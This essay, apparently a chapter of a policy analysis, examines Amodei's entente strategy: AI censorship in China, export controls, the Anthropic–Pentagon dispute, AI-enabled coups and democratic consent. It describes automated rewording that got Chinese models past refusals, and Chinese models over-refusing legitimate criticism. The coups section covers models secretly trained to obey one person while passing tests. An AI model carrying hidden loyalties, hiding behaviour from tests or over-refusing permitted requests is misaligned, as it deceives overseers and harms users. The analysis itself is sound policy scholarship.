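People who fear punishment tell their rulers what the rulers want to hear. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a dangerous new virus, which gave other doctors a reason to stay quiet. China's censors tolerate some criticism partly because the government learns from it about corrupt officials and local grievances. Liu and colleagues point out that chatbots which refuse to help people criticise the government deprive it of some of this information. When they asked three models to classify such requests, the models correctly labelled 95% of the critical ones as not involving organising. The models still refused many of them, perhaps because a company risks more by allowing too much than by blocking too much.

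AI might help rulers learn what people think from what they do instead of what they say. But fear has already distorted the data it learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship. An AI censor became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, and its accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. Adding text from freer countries to its training data made it more accurate, so the open internet in those countries may help authoritarian censors.

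Censorship also leaves gaps in the training data of Chinese models, since decades of deletions have removed most accounts of protests from the Chinese internet. Chinese developers have still come within months of the best American models, because mathematics and programming don't require information about events such as the Tiananmen protests. The gaps are a bigger problem for an AI meant to analyze Chinese politics.

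The restrictions are also easy to get round. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts at each. The models helped with 74.5% of them. Most people won't try that hard, as the Beijing students who ignored a free VPN showed, and the Chinese government has long relied on this. But the government can't be sure what hundreds of millions of people will get a chatbot to say.

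### What China's security minister fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about AI in an article for the regulator's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, on 13 September 2026. According to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026), he listed six major risks and put the threat to China's political system and official ideology first. He accused "hostile forces" of using generative AI to spread political rumours and stir up hostility cheaply and in large quantities. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a possible example, a fake video of Xi Jinping announcing something he never said.

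Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit security holes. According to Martin, Chen did not claim that anyone had used them against China, but the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that he had described them as weapons already in use. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

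Chen and Amodei both expect AI to make it much easier to change people's minds, and both think this could threaten the Communist Party. Amodei hopes for much of this, but Chen fears it and concludes that the party needs more control over AI. Infobae quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who read Chen's article as a message that China will never trade its political security for international agreements on AI safety. If Gao is right, China is unlikely to accept Amodei's condition that members of the coalition give up AI-powered repression.

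### Denying chips and hoping for change

Amodei's case for denying chips to China rests heavily on the danger of AI-enabled repression. He writes that it makes no sense to sell the Communist Party the tools for building "an AI totalitarian state" and possibly conquering the democracies. But the better AI works as a means of control, the less free information and prosperity can weaken autocracies from within. If it works badly, the hope of internal change is more realistic, but the case for denying chips then rests mostly on the military danger.

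The two positions are compatible if the chip controls work in time. China would then have today's imperfect surveillance but not the much stronger kind that Amodei forecasts, and its people could still be open to outside influence. Political change would have to come within a few years, because he doesn't expect the controls to delay China for longer. Treisman's findings suggest that if prosperity promotes democracy, it takes much longer than that.

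The export controls also seem unlikely to prevent mass surveillance. China built the systems that Beraja and colleagues studied before the controls existed. Processing everyone's conversations might not take many advanced chips either. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people produces 20,000 tokens of speech and messages a day, and one chip can process 10,000 tokens a second, roughly what DeepSeek reported for its own large model in 2025. About 32,000 chips could then process everything, not counting recording and transcribing speech. Tens of thousands of H200s have probably reached the Chinese mainland already. The controls would do more to limit uses that need many copies of a very capable model, such as investigating every suspect or arguing with every citizen for years.

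In his 2026 essay, Amodei relies less on change from within than he did in 2024. He argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter these tools, and that people living under an autocracy won't have it. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to contain autocracies and limit their abuses from outside, and democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. This fits his fears about AI-enabled control better, but it replaces the gradual spread of freedom with a long contest between security services, and it would give Chen better evidence for his claims about hostile forces. Amodei's proposed taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism would not need spies, but a ruler who thinks his survival depends on these tools has little reason to respect it.

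Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference avoids the contradiction, but it would leave China's people to live with whatever surveillance their government could build.

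## Freedom inside the leading states

In step 7 of the entente strategy, the leading states stay free. Amodei gave this very little attention in 2024. He wrote about the abuse of AI almost entirely as something autocracies do, and about how AI could improve democracies. He hoped it could make courts fairer and public services easier to access, and could gather the opinions of large numbers of people and help them find common ground. He also suggested that AI could watch for violations of rights by police and courts, but a government would have to want that. These proposals would help a well-meaning government that is slow or short of staff, but they offer little protection against one that wants to keep power.

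### Amodei's rule

By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more worried. He ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that lead in AI second, ahead of autocracies with large data centres and AI companies. Democracies have laws to stop governments from using soldiers and spies against their own people. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops to enforce the law. But a government that needs few people to run its AI tools might get round such laws, and he notes that some safeguards are already eroding. In September 2025, for instance, a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles, and the administration appealed.

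Amodei proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to the four uses of AI that he thinks favour autocrats most.

He treats mass surveillance of a country's own people as a "bright red line" and doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent it. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Computing power wouldn't be an obstacle, because processing everything that 340 million Americans say and write would take fewer than 8,000 chips, on the same assumptions that gave about 32,000 for China.

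American agencies can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden revealed that the National Security Agency had bought records of Americans' internet use. That April the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for closing this loophole.

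It is harder to say how much surveillance counts as "mass". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks through Palantir, which also helps the American immigration agency ICE track down migrants. ICE looks for particular people, but may look for millions of them.

Propaganda aimed at a country's own people is Amodei's other red line. But democratic governments also try to persuade their citizens, for example to get vaccinated or join the army. A health ministry's chatbot that argued patiently with each unvaccinated person might save many lives, and it would work much like a propaganda ministry's. Amodei can't settle this case by resemblance to autocracies alone, because both kinds of government run public campaigns. He would need a further test, such as whether people are told who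 runs the chatbot and can refuse to talk to it.

He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, since they could defend Ukraine or Taiwan. He told CBS in February that they may eventually be needed if adversaries deploy them first, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. In June he proposed banning their use inside the United States by the police or the army. He also wants courts and legislators to oversee the weapons and any AI that commands them. A legal panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority. But judges are slow, and an enemy could try to use the off switch.

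The rule helps least with strategic advice. A president could ask an AI how to deter an invasion and then how to divide the opposition. The second question may well break the rule, but outsiders wouldn't know he had asked it. Amodei suggests oversight by the other branches of government. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. This would help a defendant in court, but it wouldn't help an opposition party whose government gets better strategic advice from AI.

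| Use of AI | Under the January rule | Added in June | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Forbidden | End government purchases of bulk personal data | How much surveillance counts as "mass" |
| Mass propaganda at home | Forbidden | Nothing specific | Where public information ends |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Allowed for defence, with great caution | Ban at home; answer to courts and legislators | Who could stop them in time |
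| Strategic advice | Allowed, with great caution | Equal AI for people facing government action | How outsiders would learn of misuse |

The rule covers what a democracy does to its own people much better than what it does to foreigners. Amodei supports covert action against autocracies, so he accepts much of what he would forbid a democracy to do at home. He also does not say who applies the rule when a government and its AI supplier disagree.

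### What other developers would leave to the government

Sam Altman of OpenAI would leave more to elected leaders. In February 2026 he said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government. He said he would also be terrified of a government that approved mass domestic surveillance, but he did not say what a company should do if the two fears conflict.

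Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska criticise engineers who enjoy their country's protection and refuse to build its weapons. Karp answers worries about surveillance mainly by pointing to Palantir's software, which can restrict who sees which data and record what each user looks up. These controls can catch an official who spies on a former wife, but they don't help when the abuse is government policy. In March 2026 Karp warned that AI companies would invite nationalisation if they took people's office jobs and refused to help the armed forces.

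Leopold Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to protect freedom at home, and Mark Zuckerberg trusts the wide release of models to do so. Amodei asks for more new legal limits on democratic governments than either of them. He has also had to decide how to respond when his own government rejected his limits.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

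Amodei explained the exceptions in a statement on 26 February. He argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could infer from data the government can buy. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought today's AI was not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and he offered to work with the department to make it more reliable.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. The Pentagon thought the law was a sufficient limit and that a supplier should not be able to veto a military operation. Anthropic thought some harmful uses were still legal.

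Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to compel it to cooperate under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He and Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government normally uses the supply chain label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The defence department could have ended the contract through ordinary procurement rules, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out.

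Other developers were willing to take Anthropic's place. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement included the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But it allowed all lawful uses and defined the limits largely by existing law, which was the gap Amodei had complained about. After heavy criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for lawful use on classified networks.

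Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law the government used | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government in late March | Refused to block it in April |
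| Main ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the government, on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism of the government, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She called the government's record "slim".

In Washington, the judges had weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. In September two of them upheld Hegseth's decision. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's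 version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed these problems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

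Until Anthropic wins in Washington, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work take a legal risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic describes only two, much narrower exceptions. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", though it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

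The Pentagon's argument is easier to defend than its conduct. A company that can switch off or alter a military system in use has power that no voter gave it. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so one businessman determined the outcome of a military operation. But a company has much less power when it only refuses to sell a product for a particular purpose, and the government could buy elsewhere, as it did. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which Amodei says he wants.

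The dispute also exposed a weakness in relying on developers to protect citizens. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, and it reportedly cost the company billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes to Anthropic's own estimate. Competitors deciding how firmly to insist on limits will have noticed that loss.

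### How a few people could seize power

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed the fences to get in and voted against the decree within three hours. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a senior commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. With an obedient drone force, Yoon would not have needed those soldiers. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison. South Korea is a rich democracy and a founding member of Pax Silica, so such attempts to seize power are possible inside the coalition.

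Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could let someone seize power without many people's cooperation:

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him, and nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
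2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company, or a hacker, trains a model to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. The army and the government then adopt it. If AI systems build their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy, and use it before others catch up.

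The entente strategy makes the third more likely. It aims for a large lead, and whoever controls the coalition's leading models would then have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over China. The danger is greatest if a single project develops the models, as Aschenbrenner proposes for the final stage, because it could give officials the means to ignore the constitution he relies on.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and secure them against tampering by employees as well as spies. They also recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, so that no one office has a monopoly on them. Governments, they argue, should write rules for the legitimate use of AI, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single official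 commands a large force of military robots.

Buying an army's AI from several companies makes a secret takeover of the whole army much less likely but partial sabotage more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's model has an independent 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 5% chance that somebody secretly controls all of it. If three companies supply a third each, the chance that at least two of the models have a secret loyalty is about 0.7%, and those models might not be loyal to the same person. But the chance that at least one model has a secret loyalty rises to 14%. The protection against a full takeover shrinks if the companies train their models on each other's output, since a hidden loyalty might then spread.

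Sharing capabilities widely makes the lead harder to guard, because every court, legislature or opposition party with access to the best model is another place where a foreign spy could steal or copy it.

Training AI to refuse illegal orders is difficult because it may have to judge an order's legality before a court does. Yoon claimed that his decree was constitutional, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not. An AI in command of drones would have had to decide within minutes. It could always refuse to act against legislators, which is simpler than judging the law, but a government that feared a real insurrection would resist buying such a system. The September ruling on Anthropic also gives suppliers a reason to avoid refusals, because the court counted Claude's refusals as evidence of a security risk.

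A coup of this kind would need AI far more capable and more widely used than today's. The leader would also have to govern afterwards, when workers could strike or sabotage the economy. But Amodei expects AI to do much of their work too, which would weaken that check.

### Power held by the companies

Amodei counts AI companies among the threats, though he calls this "somewhat awkward". They control large data centres, understand the models best and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and police, so it would be illegal for them to build most of what an AI autocracy needs. But a company could use its chatbot to shape its users' opinions without anyone noticing. He compares the danger to the East India Company, which came to rule much of India.

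He proposes that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products to spread propaganda for themselves. He also thinks they need more internal checks than ordinary firms. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that was to choose a majority of the company's directors under the arrangement announced in 2023, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and has had many more shareholders to answer to since then.

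OpenAI's experience shows how weak a board's check on a chief executive can be. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him.

In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, though he wasn't sure about handing anything over and expected the arrangement to take years. Joint control would protect citizens better than control by the US government alone, but the US would have to give up power over its most valuable technology, and nothing it did in 2026 suggests that it would.

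### How free the leading states are

Freedom House still rates the United States as free. In its 2026 edition, which covers 2025, it gave the country 81 points out of 100, down from 84 a year earlier and 94 in 2010. China had 9 points in the 2025 edition.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, was more severe. Its 2026 report moved the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" for the first time in more than 50 years. An electoral democracy holds free elections but protects individual rights less well and has weaker checks on the executive than a liberal democracy. The American score on V-Dem's index fell by about 24% in one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179.

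Both organisations rely on expert judgement, which alarming news may influence. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have found much less evidence of worldwide democratic decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. On the other hand, the scores cover only events before 2026, so they do not reflect the government's treatment of Anthropic.

The two ratings differ partly because V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to whether courts and legislatures can restrain the president. Step 7 also depends on whether they can. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, but its checks on the president have been weakening. Finland and Norway score near the top of both lists but have almost none of the computing power.

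### Good democracies and bad autocracies

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the American left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, goes further and rejects the division between democracies and authoritarian states on which the entente strategy rests. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. On this view, whether other countries should fear China depends on whether it is aggressive abroad.

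By that standard, the magazine argues, the United States is much more dangerous. It invaded Vietnam, overthrew governments around the world and fought the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Under Trump it has captured Venezuela's president, sought regime change in Iran and Cuba and threatened to seize Greenland. China has done nothing comparable, in the magazine's view, and has repeatedly warned against a new Cold War. The word "entente" also recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. Current Affairs wants Washington to work with China and strengthen the United Nations, which Amodei's January essay does not mention.

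The argument is strongest against the assumption that being autocratic is what makes a country threatening. Political scientists have found that established democracies almost never fight each other but often fight other countries. A coalition of democracies could therefore be at peace internally and still frighten countries outside it. Amodei's rule would not prevent this, because it forbids only what makes a democracy resemble an autocracy. American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, and a human-planned raid on a foreign capital crosses neither of Amodei's red lines.

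The magazine is too generous to China. Beijing threatens to take Taiwan by force, its coastguard has repeatedly rammed Philippine boats, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Until recently China also had much less power to project abroad, so its past restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do with a lead in AI. Amodei's case also rests on repression inside China, which he thinks would be terrible for its people if it became permanent, even if no other country suffered. That is a reason to oppose the repression, but a weaker reason to give another government military superiority.

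Amodei thinks nobody should hold this much power unchecked, and he applies this to companies. Current Affairs applies the same reasoning to the United States.

### Whether the public consented

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. She also cited several of Amodei's remarks, including one from February that people would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Altman had already called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea".

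Amodei replied the same day on X. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI that governs people and AI that does a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He compared the first to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made faster decisions. He accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control while building the same products. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he thought governments, society, companies and individuals should share decisions about how much AI does by itself. The Straits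 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that this misses the main objection, and that a democratic process for something so important would begin by deciding whether to build it. He says nobody voted for a machine meant to replace human labour, and he doesn't believe any public would. He asked Amodei whether any country's people would choose to build one, or would permit recursive improvement if a citizens' assembly or a referendum put the question to them.

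Lovely adds that AI companies usually mean something narrower by democracy. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles Claude should follow, but the company decided what to do with the answers and did not ask whether Claude should exist. Lovely finds that when Amodei talks about elected governments, he puts off their involvement. In February Amodei said representative governments might one day help write Claude's principles, but he wouldn't do this now because legislation is too slow. In September he said joint governance would take years, while he thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Lovely asks the reader to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to giving governments a say in its use.

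The usual answer is that democracies don't vote on new technologies in advance. No electorate approved the car or the internet, and legislatures regulated both once they saw the effects. Amodei can't easily use this answer, because he insists that AI is nothing like the internet and that waiting to see the effects could be disastrous. His own proposals are a better answer, because they would give elected governments real power over AI companies, including his. In June he asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and in November for legal speed limits on recursive improvement. Both proposals still assume that somebody will build powerful AI.

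Lovely is less convincing about what people would choose. A poll that Castro cites found that 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but people often object to local building projects whose products they use. The result of a referendum would also depend on the question asked. Voters who would refuse to build a machine that takes their jobs might agree to build one before China does, and might change their minds again if they thought China could be persuaded to stop.

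An American vote would still leave out most of the people the technology would affect. The entente strategy offers people in other countries benefits but no say in whether anyone should build powerful AI.

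## Whether the benefits depend on winning

The entente strategy combines the claim that AI will bring abundance with the claim that democracies must stay ahead in it, though either could be true without the other. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei keeps the two fairly separate at first, covering medicine, mental health and poverty in three chapters before he mentions a coalition. He says in the introduction that market forces make many of AI's benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. The claims meet in step 4 of the strategy, where the coalition offers the benefits in exchange for support. This bargain requires that the coalition be able to withhold them.

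### Which benefits need a winner

One country can use a vaccine recipe without leaving less of it for others. Chips are scarce, so whoever owns them decides who gets them. A country can have military superiority only if another is weaker. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional" for goods whose value depends on others not having them.

| Benefit | Examples | Does it require a lead? | Use as a bargaining tool |
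|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Vaccine recipes, crop varieties, published model weights | No, once it exists | Weak after publication |
| Scarce goods and services | Chips, doses of a new drug, access to a private model | No, but a supplier must agree | Strong if there is no other supplier |
| Advantage over others | Military superiority, power to set the rules | Yes | The leader can offer protection, but can't share the advantage with everyone |
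| Time to make AI safe | Months of testing before release | Only if rivals won't slow down too | Rivals could create it together by agreement |

In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million protein structures, and a biologist in Beijing or Tehran can use them free of charge. Their release did not depend on democracies winning first, and using them does not require support for any country's foreign policy. Most of the benefits in Amodei's first three chapters also begin as knowledge, but patents, secrecy and export controls can make it scarce.

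The Trump administration wants the world to run American models on American hardware partly to keep its leverage over increasingly powerful AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. A supplier has much less leverage over a government that has already downloaded a model or saved its own crop seed.

Proponents link abundance to victory by arguing that a race brings the benefits sooner, that only democracies would share them, and that an authoritarian lead would cancel them.

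### Whether a race brings them sooner

Rivalry can drive governments to spend for prestige, as in the US-Soviet Space Race, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites as a possible parallel for AI. It has also sometimes produced useful inventions quickly. In 1967 Mao Zedong's government began a secret military programme to find malaria drugs for North Vietnam's soldiers. Within about five years, a team led by Tu Youyou had extracted artemisinin, now the basis of the standard malaria treatments. But secrecy slowed the drug's spread. Chinese scientists first published its structure in 1977, and the World Health Organization did not recommend combination treatments based on it until 2001.

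Companies pay for most AI development, and they already compete hard with each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. OpenAI would want to beat Anthropic even if China had no AI industry. Fear of China may still speed up development by helping companies get power lines and lighter regulation. But Amodei expects experiments and clinical trials to take time however clever the AI is, so getting better AI a few months sooner might bring a cure forward by less than that.

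Getting the benefits sooner also has to justify any added risk. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine would prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 30 million lives. Racing to gain that year would lose more lives than it saved, on average, if it raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.37 percentage points (30 million divided by the 8.2 billion people alive today). This crude calculation ignores future generations, and someone who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible will reject it. But Amodei now wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, so he accepts that some delay to the benefits can be worthwhile.

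### Whether only democracies would share them

China's AI companies are strong evidence against the claim that the benefits of AI depend on democracies winning. Most of the leading ones publish the weights of their best models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private and refuse to serve several countries. In 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek as "freely available", though in a warning about harm to users' privacy and security. That warning applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service, not to a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own computers, although the model may still have political bias or security flaws.

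The Chinese companies publish their models partly to win users abroad while they lack the chips to serve everyone, so they may stop. A free model is also worth much less than a free health service, and China has promised WAICO's members little beyond training places.

The Soviet Union and the United States worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed the effort to the World Health Organization in 1958 and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that ended the disease in 1977. Amodei cites this campaign as evidence that the world can distribute cures, but doesn't mention the rivals' cooperation. Even as the Soviet government helped, its scientists were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

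The United States has probably done more for global health than any autocracy. Its AIDS programme, PEPFAR, has saved about 25 million lives since 2003 by the American government's estimate. But in January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, which interrupted treatment in many countries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States kept nearly all of its early vaccine doses, then donated more than any other country. China supplied other countries with more than a billion doses in 2021, most of them sold. Democracies may be more likely to share, but their record is not good enough to support the claim that the benefits of AI will be shared only if democracies win.

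### Whether an authoritarian lead would cancel them

Living standards can improve under autocracy. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since about 1980, and life expectancy there is now about 79 years, close to that in the United States. But the Chinese Communist Party had earlier caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, while local officials reported excellent harvests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has had a major famine, because a free press and elections force governments to act. People under an autocracy may receive the benefits of AI, but they have less power to demand them, and would have even less if AI replaced the workers their ruler needs.

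The claim that the benefits depend on democracies winning is stronger for freedom than for medicine. Cures would still work in a world under permanent surveillance, but Amodei would not call that world a success, and few people in democracies would either.

Even so, losing a race need not be the worst outcome. *Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which people play governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI. Its facilitators report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that players acting as China tend to make AI safety a priority, so games that China wins often end with lower safety risks. The facilitators, who say they are strongly committed to Western values, became more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years, especially when an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. They think such a victory would be far better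 than a global catastrophe. The games reflect how players imagine China's government would act, and it may act differently. After winning, China would also have little need to honour the agreement, much like the coalition in step 5 with its own promises.

### Medicine and growth in exchange for support

Amodei ends his chapter on poverty by speaking of the dignity and equality that "we owe to every human being on earth". In the next chapter, his proposed coalition of democracies trades the benefits of AI for political support. If people are owed a cure, making it conditional on that support is worse than driving a hard bargain. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what would, or should, have happened without it. On this account, a shop that sells bread makes an offer, but a debtor who will repay a loan only if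 the lender votes his way makes a threat, because the lender should get the money anyway.

Amodei could reply that nobody is owed 20% growth, and that poor countries would also suffer if autocracies dominated the world. Some conditions protect the recipients, such as his 2026 requirement that governments give up AI-powered repression. But if a ruler refuses, the people the condition was meant to protect go without the medicine.

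In 2000, the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights said that states should never restrict another country's supply of medicines to apply political or economic pressure. Its comment is not binding, and the United States has not ratified the underlying treaty. An embargo is also worse than a failure to give, but a coalition that stopped companies from selling a cure to countries outside it would be doing nearly what the committee condemned.

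Research on aid suggests that political conditions also have practical drawbacks. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's American aid rises by 59% while it holds a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, so donors pay for support. But Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring (2018) found that aid given during those terms did less for economic growth. Thad Dunning (2004) found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa was associated with more democracy only after the Cold War had begun to wind down. He argued that until then Western donors couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw aid, for fear of losing clients to Moscow. A new contest with China would weaken donors' conditions in the same way.

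Governments also refuse conditions they find insulting. In 2005 Brazil, a democracy with a respected AIDS programme, turned down about $40 million in American AIDS grants because recipients had to condemn prostitution. In March 2021 Paraguay's foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered Chinese vaccines if the country broke off relations with Taiwan. The ministry could not confirm that they spoke for Beijing, which denied any such bargain. Most people in democracies would find such an offer disgraceful, and a democratic coalition would need to explain why its own conditional offer of AI benefits was different.

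Withholding a medicine works only while nobody else can make it. In 2000 a year's treatment with a combination of AIDS drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350. Medicine is the hardest benefit to justify withholding, and it is also one of the hardest to withhold for long, because an AI-designed drug would be easier to copy than an advanced chip.

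### How OpenAI joined the two claims

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI agreed with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for", and said the plan could ensure that American AI prevailed over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. It asked for protection from state laws on AI for companies that cooperate with the federal government, a right to train models on copyrighted work, faster construction of data centres and power lines, and more government purchases of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and finds that OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal.

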